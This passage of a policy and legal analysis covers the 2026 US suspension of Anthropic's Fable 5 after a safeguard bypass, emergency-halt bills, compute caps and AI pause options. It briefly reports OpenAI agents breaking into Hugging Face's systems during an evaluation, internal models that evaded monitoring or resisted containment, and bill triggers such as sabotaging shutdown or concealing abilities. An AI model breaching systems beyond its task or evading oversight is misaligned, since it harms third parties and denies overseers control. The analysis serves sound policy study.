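Administration officials argued that the flaw was dangerous and that Anthropic had not taken it seriously. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the flaw made a cyber weapon usable. He also said, as Rozenshtein reports, that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that the company refused. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

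Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor weaknesses in software. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company warned that recalling models over such flaws would stop nearly all new releases across the industry, because every developer's safeguards can be bypassed. It later tested less capable models, including some from other companies, and found that they could identify the same weaknesses. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's view of the risk.

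If weaker models could do the same work, shutting down Fable 5 did little to stop attackers from doing it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government published no evidence against it. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the letter rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said CAISI is the part of Commerce that makes such assessments. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

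Officials may still have had reason for caution. Someone had bypassed the model's safeguards within days of the release, and Anthropic itself said the model was better than any other at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. A more serious bypass might have followed. That possibility supports close monitoring and quick repairs more clearly than a worldwide ban, but outsiders cannot judge how urgent the danger was without seeing the officials' evidence.

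### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce on June 15. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it returned first because officials could choose who used it.

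Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the withdrawal letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

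Anthropic also publicly promised to give officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and offered staff and computing power for government testing. The company had already been doing some of this voluntarily. But it now made its commitments on future releases under an explicit threat, which CAISI's testing agreements had lacked.

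### Whether export law covered the models

The letter cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of ECRA, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

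On June 15, Rozenshtein, a law professor, judged it plausible that the government had the authority to issue the order. The letter did not become public until the next day, so he had to consider several things that Commerce might be trying to control. The table applies his distinctions to four hypothetical people.

| Person | Control on the weights | Control on dangerous outputs | Control on all access |
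|---|---|---|---|
| French engineer at Anthropic who handles the weights | Covered | Covered if the model produces such outputs for her | Covered |
| Russian hacker who gets attack code from the model | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Indian student in Ohio who asks for help with an essay | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| American citizen who gets attack code from the model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

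Rozenshtein thought that export law fit model weights best and could arguably cover dangerous outputs, but that it was far from clear that using a model remotely is an export. The actual letter restricted all access, so his article supports it less than the word "plausible" suggests. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, responds to the letter's published text and calls its legal basis novel and uncertain.

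#### Controlled technology

ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the letter did not identify any such item. As Rozenshtein suggested, Commerce could have answered that the models give people information they need to build hacking tools. But the license requirement applied regardless of what a user asked for, including help with an essay.

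BIS's control list was little help to the government. According to Morrison Foerster, its entry for model weights came from the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS deleted the entry in November. The missing entry alone would not have defeated the order, because section 744.22(b) applies to any item subject to BIS's regulations.

The Harvard Law Review essay also suggests that Anthropic could have used an exception for software that is already widely available. This argument seems weaker because Anthropic had never published Fable 5's weights, even though many people could use the model.

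#### Prompts, exports and releases

When a customer in Berlin asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the server and only the answer reaches Germany. Under BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing, remote use of software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. That advice was still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent the letter. The House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would be largely unnecessary if BIS already controlled remote use.

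For foreign nationals inside the United States, Commerce had to show a "release" of technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access does not count as a release, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, source code or design.

Commerce's best reply is that a foreign developer could acquire some of Fable 5's abilities without obtaining its weights. The developer could use distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this.

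The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from the object code that a computer runs, yet BIS's rules exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make every prompt a release. This comparison is persuasive for someone who asks a few questions but less so for a company that sends millions to copy the model's abilities, a distinction the letter did not make.

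#### Every foreign national

Even if each answer was an export, the letter covered far more people than section 744.22 describes. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But it found no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

The government could argue that only a general ban would work, because an intelligence officer can easily pose as an ordinary customer. Rozenshtein observes that such a ban depends on showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point on which the two sides disagreed.

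Section 4817 is a better basis for a worldwide control because it concerns kinds of technology rather than particular users, but it raises a question about procedure. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to ask Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they understood section 4817 to require (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later said that is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review license applications. His answer described BIS's usual practice but did not settle what section 4817 requires for an emerging technology.

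Commerce's claim that every answer is an export looks like the weakest part of its case, because BIS's own guidance contradicts it. A court might still have upheld the order, because ECRA leaves little room to challenge export decisions.

IEEPA, the emergency statute in the tariff case, would not have been a safer choice. The Treasury Department already uses it to restrict some cloud services for Russia, but the statute's exception for informational materials might protect a model's answers.

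### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington to have the order canceled and signaled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). In *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, the company argued that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and IEEPA, and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials.

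Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge decided whether an agency could shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process, which Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said had always been the issue in dispute.

The government can therefore repeat its export argument in another letter. But its later conduct gives the argument little support, since BIS's November chip rule did not depend on treating remote use as an export.

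### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still off the market, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it gave access to around 20 companies.

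OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company gave officials the names of proposed customers and officials gave feedback. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps useful tools from the public and from people who defend computer networks. It had agreed to the arrangement because it thought this was the best way to reach a wider release within weeks.

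Axios reported that the administration approved the wider release in early July. OpenAI made the model public on July 9. Chief executive Sam Altman told CNBC that there had been a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026). The limited release had lasted 13 days, and the government had not issued an export order against OpenAI or, as far as is known, threatened one.

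### Is this licensing without a statute?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. It points out that the administration influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The center sees the order against Anthropic as a threat to every other developer, which makes later cooperation voluntary in name only. It accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But it objects that Congress never created this system and that no public rules limit it.

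The center worries most about favoritism. A president could secretly approve one political party as a trusted partner and reject the other, or delay a model while allowing a competitor's. This concern is more serious because the Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which led to a lawsuit, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. That history does not prove that Commerce acted out of hostility, but it explains why critics wanted to see the evidence, particularly as officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

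The best reply is that the events of June and July don't fit the definite legal meaning of licensing. Under a licensing law, a company breaks the law by releasing a product without permission. Anthropic released Fable 5 without a license, and the government didn't accuse it of any offense for doing so. OpenAI could lawfully have refused the White House's request. Executive Order 14409 also contains an explicit statement that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing. On this view, officials dealt with one urgent risk, lifted the restrictions once Anthropic had improved its safeguards, and then reached an agreement with OpenAI, which wanted to avoid a similar dispute.

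This reply is right about the law but overstates how much choice developers have. Kessler told the House committee that BIS can restrict the spread of a model if its developer avoids the order's voluntary process, and that companies now know this. A senior official thus publicly linked the voluntary review to compulsory powers. OpenAI's explanation is also consistent with the company having expected a longer delay if it refused than if it agreed.

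In practice, the government can make cautious developers seek its approval. But this approval protects a developer less than a license normally would, because there is no published standard to rely on and officials can change their minds. A developer prepared to refuse could still test the government's reading of export law in court.

### Stopping one model and supervising them all

The case shows that an administration with a disputed legal theory can stop a model within hours. It could act that quickly because it skipped the steps that would let others check the decision, namely a public rule, a published finding and formal approval from other departments. Anthropic was also unusually exposed because it had foreign customers and employees and could not quickly separate them from everyone else.

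The same method would work poorly as a permanent system. Officials would have to send each company its own letter, and competitors would not know what standard to meet. The developer or its customers could sue over any letter. A new commerce secretary could also withdraw every letter without a public procedure.

Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly approach that needs no new statute. BIS could identify the abilities that worry it and publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category on its control list. Every developer could then see the threshold, which would make treatment more equal, but BIS would still have to show that access to a model is an export. The control also would not cover Americans' use of a dangerous model or risks inside the company that built it. A system for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release at all needs a law that also covers domestic releases.

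### What a statute should contain

Anthropic opposed the June order, but said in a statement on June 12 that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts. Shortly before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that outside assessors evaluate the risks and that the law protect companies from political favoritism. After the government withdrew the order, Anthropic added that the rules should apply equally to all frontier developers.

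Critics of the order asked for many of the same protections. The Cato Institute wants Congress to set a framework so that companies know the rules in advance and officials treat similar models alike. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions if the government disclosed them, the company could challenge them in court and Congress could override them. It described the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, two bills that would grant emergency powers, as early attempts at such a law.

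The Atlantic Council's proposal is the most detailed. It would have Congress require:

- public criteria for restricting a model, including how severe a flaw must be
- a written finding by CAISI before BIS enforces a restriction
- notice to the commerce and intelligence committees within 48 hours
- an end to emergency orders after 30 days, unless officials renew them with new evidence.

Under these rules, Congress would have received an explanation by June 14, four days before the House members wrote to ask for one. CAISI would have had to state in writing whether the Amazon report justified a shutdown. The 30-day limit would have changed less, because the order lasted only 18 days. A company can lose a great deal in that time, so a quick appeal would have mattered more to Anthropic than an expiry date.

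The proposal would also require officials to find "broad, ongoing harm" before they issued an emergency order suspending public access to a model. No one had shown that the Fable 5 flaw had caused any harm, so the June order would probably have failed this test. But the test could also stop officials from acting against a model that was about to enable its first serious attack. A statute meant to prevent disasters would need to let them act on strong evidence of future harm, with a fast review afterward.

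Members of Congress focused on the evidence for the order and on equal treatment of developers. The four House members asked Lutnick 12 sets of questions, including what criteria Commerce had used, whether other public models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had gotten a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked whether Commerce would use notice-and-comment rulemaking if it planned to apply the control to other developers. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, objected that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of transparent rules for everyone. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases, but told the committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

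## Compute caps and pauses in AI development

The June 2026 order against Anthropic stopped people from using two finished models, but the company could keep training their successors. Slowing AI development means limiting training. A developer can limit its own training at any time, but no statute lets the federal government cap training compute. The emergency bills that House members introduced in July would let officials stop particular dangerous models, but not every model above a certain size.

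### Four measures that people call a pause

| Measure | Who decides | What they must control | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own pause | The developer | Its own training or releases | Until the developer changes its mind |
| Emergency halt | Officials | One model, including copies and modified versions | Days or months |
| Standing cap or license | A legislature, usually through an agency | Every large training run or release in the country | Until the law changes |
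| General moratorium | A legislature, or several governments together | All work above some level of ability | A fixed period, until developers meet set conditions, or permanently |

Officials need evidence that a particular model is dangerous to order an emergency halt, while to enforce a compute cap they only have to show that a training run exceeds the limit. That is easier to prove, but a cap also stops large models that would have been harmless.

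U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is an example of a standing license. It would require developers of the most compute-intensive models to go through an Energy Department testing program before deploying them. Developers who deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million per day, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. The bill restricts deployment, so it would not by itself stop a developer from training a larger model. The last action listed in LegisLetter's *S. 2938* is the bill's referral to a Senate committee on September 29, 2025.

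### A ban on training above 10^26 FLOP

Suppose the federal government bans anyone from training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume the developer gets 40% of their full speed.

- The chips together perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second.
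- Reaching the limit takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds.
- There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the developer reaches the limit in about 29 days.

The same training run would take less than three days with a million chips and more than nine months with 10,000. To enforce the ban, inspectors would therefore need to know both how many chips a developer used and how long those chips had been training the same model. A quarterly report on past training would come too late, because the developer with 100,000 chips could complete three such runs in a quarter. Officials would need advance notice of large runs and some way to check the developer's figures.

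The ban would also need a rule on later training. The FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning toward a model's compute total. If the ban used the same definition, a developer could not fine-tune a model that was already over the limit, even to make it safer. Congress would probably have to add an exception for safety fixes.

A fixed limit also becomes less effective as training methods improve. If a new method halved the computing power needed for a given level of ability, a model that once took 2 × 10^26 operations would fit under the cap. Officials would then need the power to lower the limit. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the Act's reporting threshold but not lower it. That is reasonable for a reporting law meant to spare weaker models, but would be a serious flaw in a cap.

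The ban would stop developers from training more models above the threshold, but it would not return AI to an earlier level of ability, because companies could keep using the models they already have.

### Could officials impose the ban under existing law?

Several existing powers could make a large training run harder, but each has a gap.

| Existing power | How officials might use it | Where it fails |
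|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Keep foreign engineers away from controlled technology | Americans can still train models on chips in the United States |
| IEEPA, the emergency sanctions law | Block deals with foreign investors or customers | Training by a purely American company involves no foreign interest |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Make the developer report the run | The developer only has to answer questions |
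| Defense Production Act, Title I | Direct chips to other work | Officials have used Title I to increase production, not to prevent it |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Close a data center in an emergency | The device must emit radio waves and be suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles |
| Federal contract conditions | Forbid contractors to train above the limit | A developer can give up its contracts |
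| FTC Act | Sue over an unfair practice | A large training run does not in itself injure consumers |

The broadest of these powers is in Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used Title I to speed up production of masks and ventilators. The Institute for Law & AI suggested that officials could also use it to ration chips and to order developers that did not meet safety conditions to put other work ahead of dangerous models. The institute said this kind of licensing would be more aggressive than any previous use of the law.

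A compute cap would leave chips idle or move them to other work because the government considered their original work too dangerous. The government would have to explain how the Defense Production Act allows that, and vague statutory language would be a weak basis under the major questions doctrine. Title I of the Act will also lapse in December unless Congress renews it.

Combining the powers would help only partly. Export controls, IEEPA and contract conditions would hardly affect training by a developer with American staff, American investors, its own chips and no federal contracts. Officials would have to rely on Title I or section 606(c), the powers they have the least experience using in this way.

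### Two bills for emergency halts

On July 23, 2026, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Both bills would give officials explicit power to stop a frontier model. The AI Kill Switch Act is from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act covers emergency orders, and the table uses the bill's July text.

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
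|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger | A present or impending catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened |
| Can it stop training? | Yes | No |
| Can it stop internal use? | Yes | Unclear |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No stated limit |
| Review | Hearing at the Commerce Department, then a federal court | Appeal to the Department of Homeland Security |
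| Civil penalty | Up to $10 million per violation per day | Up to $20 million per day |
| Prison for willful violation | Up to 10 years | None |

#### When officials could act

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could act before anyone was hurt, but the danger would have to reach the bill's threshold for catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage). The model would also have to cause the harm in one of several listed ways, such as giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available or escaping its developer's control. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill's strongest powers all depend on this threshold, but its reporting duties cover less serious events.

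The Kill Switch Act has a lower threshold for harm but requires an incident first. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* lists four kinds of incident:

- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down
- concealment of an ability from monitoring
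- loss of control.

The Kill Switch Act covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. At an assumed rental price of $3.40 per hour, the roughly 69 million chip-hours in the example above would cost about $236 million. The bill could therefore apply to models trained with well under 10^26 FLOP, but it would not cover a laboratory that sold nothing.

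In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors present the Kill Switch Act as a response to two events of 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents and the June order against Anthropic. The bill fits the OpenAI case better. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and the agents were being evaluated at the time, but the government could argue that the test was over once they entered another company's systems. The bill would probably not have allowed the June order, because nobody had reported deaths, major damage or a loss of control.

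The FRONTIER Act might not have allowed it either, because officials would have had to conclude that the flaw in Fable 5 created an impending risk of mass injury or $1 billion in damage. But Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same software weaknesses.

#### What an order could stop

Only the FRONTIER Act would let officials halt training. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, by default, later models trained in substantial part on the model's outputs. That would make it harder for a developer to avoid the order by copying the model's abilities into a new one. However, the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer halfway through its first large run could argue that the unfinished model did not yet qualify.

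Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or fully shut down a model. An order to shut down a model would be of little use if the developer had not worked out how to do it. Officials would check that developers had carried out an order, and failing to maintain these controls could cost up to $2 million per day, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.

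Neither bill would create the 10^26 ban. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would need a written factual finding about a model to keep it suspended beyond the first 45 days, and a new finding for each renewal. The size of the training run alone would not justify extending the suspension.

#### Time limits and appeals

Suppose the FRONTIER Act were in force and the commerce secretary served a provisional order on the hypothetical developer Birch on March 1, 2027. The secretary could issue this order on a preliminary judgment. Birch would have until March 11 to request a hearing. If it requested one that day, the department would have until April 10 to decide. The provisional order would lapse on April 15 unless the secretary replaced it with a final order, which could last until July 14.

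Birch could not ask a court to review the order until it became final, unless Birch claimed the law itself was unconstitutional. Under this timetable, the 18-day order against Anthropic could have ended before the department had to rule on an appeal, without a judge considering whether the evidence was good enough. The bill would at least have required officials to give Congress a copy of the order and its preliminary basis within three days.

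The Kill Switch Act would give companies a faster appeal. A company would have 48 hours to object, and the Department of Homeland Security would then have five days to decide. But the department would review its own order, which would stay in force during the appeal and would have no expiry date.

The fines in both bills would be large for most companies. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $27 million a day, so even the lower maximum fine, $10 million, would equal more than a third of its daily revenue. For a company with five times the revenue, that share would be about 7%, and the FRONTIER Act's prison terms would probably be a stronger deterrent.

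#### The SAFE AI Act and other proposals

A third federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is at an earlier stage. Two Democrats and a Republican announced an outline of it on November 19 in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The act would leave states free to adopt stronger protections and would let officials stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger." Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that this phrase requires judgment but does not specify what evidence would be enough. The sponsors are still taking advice on the bill's text, so its deadlines and appeals could change.

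Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to go to court to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). Involving a judge from the start would protect developers better than the FRONTIER Act's late review, though officials might lose time in an emergency. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics accused the company of letting technology firms decide how many deaths are acceptable. Neely answers that a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms acceptable, but he warns that a company writing its own rules will tend to set a standard it can meet.

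None of the three federal proposals had become law by December 5, 2026. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed in August for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing AI models. The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors have not yet introduced a bill.

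California may act sooner. On November 18, the state released recommendations that include powers to order immediate shutdowns and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The Bureau of AI reports that the governor-elect intends to work on the recommendations with the legislature starting in January. These powers would need a new state statute. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would block states from requiring approval before training, but its list of preempted subjects does not mention emergency shutdowns.

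### When developers hold back their own models

A developer can stop training or withhold a model without outside approval. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies had struggled to contain or control some of these models in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problems, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

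OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The Hugging Face breach supports Anthropic's point, because the agents involved ran on an unreleased model. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse by customers, but it does little about a model that escapes its developer's control. To reduce that risk, the company would have to restrict its own use of the model or stop training it.

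Competition makes these stronger steps harder. Suppose Alder finds that its new model evades monitoring and stops work on it for six months, while its competitor Birch keeps training. Alder loses customers to Birch and may also lose some investors and researchers. If Birch then builds a model with the same problem, Alder's pause has only delayed the danger.

Alder could limit its losses by keeping the model private and using it for research. It would lose sales but could keep pace with Birch technically. Competition therefore discourages stopping training more than it discourages delaying a release. OpenAI, for example, accepted a short delay in the public release of GPT-5.6.

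Rivals can also weaken a company's written commitments. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A policy like this lets the least careful developer influence how careful the others are. Still, a pause by one company gives it time to repair its safeguards, and can give officials evidence that a problem is serious enough to justify a law.

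#### Would a joint pause break antitrust law?

If Alder and Birch both stopped, neither would lose customers to the other. But the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to stop developing better products could violate it, because customers would lose the benefits of competition. Companies that break this law face large fines, and their executives can go to prison.

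A safety motive is a weak defense against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court replied that companies cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Alder and Birch could argue that a short pause for a specific safety repair is different, but their lawyers could not promise that a court would agree.

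Some forms of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. Developers can share evidence about a dangerous ability or develop common testing standards, as the signatories of the White House Accord agreed to do. They can also jointly ask Congress to impose a pause, because antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying. Each company can still decide on its own to stop training. The risk grows if executives use a meeting about standards to agree on when they will resume training.

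The government can remove much of the antitrust risk. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defense, and gives participants a defense against antitrust suits over actions taken to carry out those agreements. The Institute for Law & AI suggested that developers could use such an agreement to pause, or to limit how fast they scale up training runs. The attorney general would first have to find that the agreement's purpose could not reasonably be achieved in a way that restricts competition less. Section 708 has no expiry date, so this option would remain if Congress let the rest of the Act lapse.

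A president who favored a joint pause could therefore start one without a new vote. But an agreement under section 708 is voluntary, so Birch could refuse to join, which would leave Alder under the same competitive pressure as before.

### Moratoria on advanced AI and data centers

A moratorium imposed by law would remove Birch's choice. On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to permanently ban artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans in most fields). The bill would also create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

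A limit on what AI models can do is harder to enforce than a limit on the computing power used to train them. A developer may not know what a model can do until it has trained it, and may already have broken the law by then. Officials would have to test models during training or stop runs well before they reached the forbidden level. A federal moratorium would also leave foreign developers free to continue unless their governments agreed to a similar limit.

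Other proposals target data centers. A video published with Baeza Garcia (2026), *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, mentions a one-year ban on AI construction associated with New York Governor Kathy Hochul and accuses Democrats of mixed messages on the subject. State and local governments are more familiar with construction than with model safety. Local officials routinely decide where companies may build and how much noise they may make, and states regulate power connections and water use.

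Local governments can also pause construction while they write new rules. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. A town worried about its power supply could therefore have good legal grounds for a temporary ban on new data centers. It would have weaker grounds if it refused a permit because an AI model might help build a weapon, since planning law is about land use.

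A ban on data center construction would have a delayed effect on training. A developer with 100,000 chips in an existing data center could complete 12 runs of 10^26 FLOP during a one-year ban. It could also install faster chips in the same building, rent computing power elsewhere or build in another state. A single town's ban would mostly affect where the chips go, but a ban across many states could eventually limit the size of training runs.

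### How far a president could go alone

A president has the best chance of imposing a pause if the threat is foreign, the evidence is strong and the pause is short. Suppose intelligence agencies learn in 2027 that a foreign government is about to steal several unfinished models and use them to attack power grids. The president could ask every developer to suspend training runs above 10^26 FLOP for 30 days while officials help secure the data centers.

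Many developers would probably agree. They can save a copy of an unfinished model and continue from it later, so a 30-day pause would delay their work without destroying it. They would also have their own reasons to prevent the theft.

To put pressure on the rest, the president could have Commerce send letters requiring a license before foreign engineers work with the models' weights or source code. This would be a more ordinary use of export law than the June order. The president could also use IEEPA to block related deals with foreign companies.

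If Congress had renewed Title I of the Defense Production Act, the government could place its own computing orders and require data centers to fill them first. The Institute for Law & AI notes that others have proposed using this power to secure computing time in a crisis. At $3.40 per chip per hour, reserving 100,000 chips for 30 days would cost about $245 million. Officials would need real defense work for the chips, because an order placed only to keep them busy would look like a disguised ban.

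A developer could sue, but it would have to persuade a judge to lift a 30-day measure despite evidence of an imminent foreign attack, and the measure might expire before the developer won.

This case becomes much weaker if the president tries to extend the pause. Companies would have more to gain from suing, and judges would have time to examine the evidence. In April 1952, President Truman seized most US steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A president who kept training suspended for a year would face a similar argument, especially if Congress had considered a moratorium and not passed it.

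The practical difficulties would also grow. Developers could move American staff onto the suspended projects and end the foreign deals that brought them under IEEPA. Taking control of a million chips for a year would cost about $30 billion, which the president could not spend unless Congress appropriated it. Once officials had secured the data centers, the original threat would become a weaker justification for continuing.

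The FRONTIER Act would also change the president's options for a short pause. Section 8 would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's models on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The president could no longer combine older laws to impose a pause on that ground, although an official who cited a lesser security risk might argue that this limit did not apply. In exchange, the Act would let the commerce secretary halt a dangerous model's training for up to 135 days before having to justify a renewal.

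## International agreements, from joint statements to ratified treaties

A US president who halted AI training at home would still have to worry about developers abroad. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They expected the next closest developer to catch up in a couple of years if only the US and China paused.

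The president can make a promise to China without asking Congress. Keeping it is harder, because the government needs legal power over American companies, and the next president may want to abandon the agreement.

### Four forms of agreement

| Form | Who must approve it | Binding under international law? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | The president or another official | No | US-China dialogue on AI, 2026 |
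| Executive agreement made by the president alone | The president | Yes | US-Soviet hotline, 1963 |
| Executive agreement backed by statute | A majority in both houses, and the president | Yes | US-Soviet freeze on missile launchers, 1972 |
| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present, then the president | Yes | US-Soviet ban on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 |

A political commitment can be a joint statement, a memorandum or a spoken promise. A government that breaks one may lose the other side's trust, but it does not violate international law.

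An executive agreement is legally binding, so the president needs a legal basis for it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department recognizes three: a treaty the Senate has already approved, a statute, and the president's own constitutional powers. The constitutional powers are strongest over matters the president already controls, such as how American diplomats and soldiers communicate with their foreign counterparts. They would easily cover an AI incident hotline, but not a limit on what private companies may train.

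In its published reports through October 2025, the State Department relied on statutes more often than on either of the other two. Some of those statutes did not mention international agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) explains that Congress can also authorize agreements explicitly, before or after the president negotiates them. The CLOUD Act, for example, allows data-sharing agreements only with countries that protect privacy and civil liberties. A similar AI statute could let a president agree on shared testing rules with any country that met certain security conditions.

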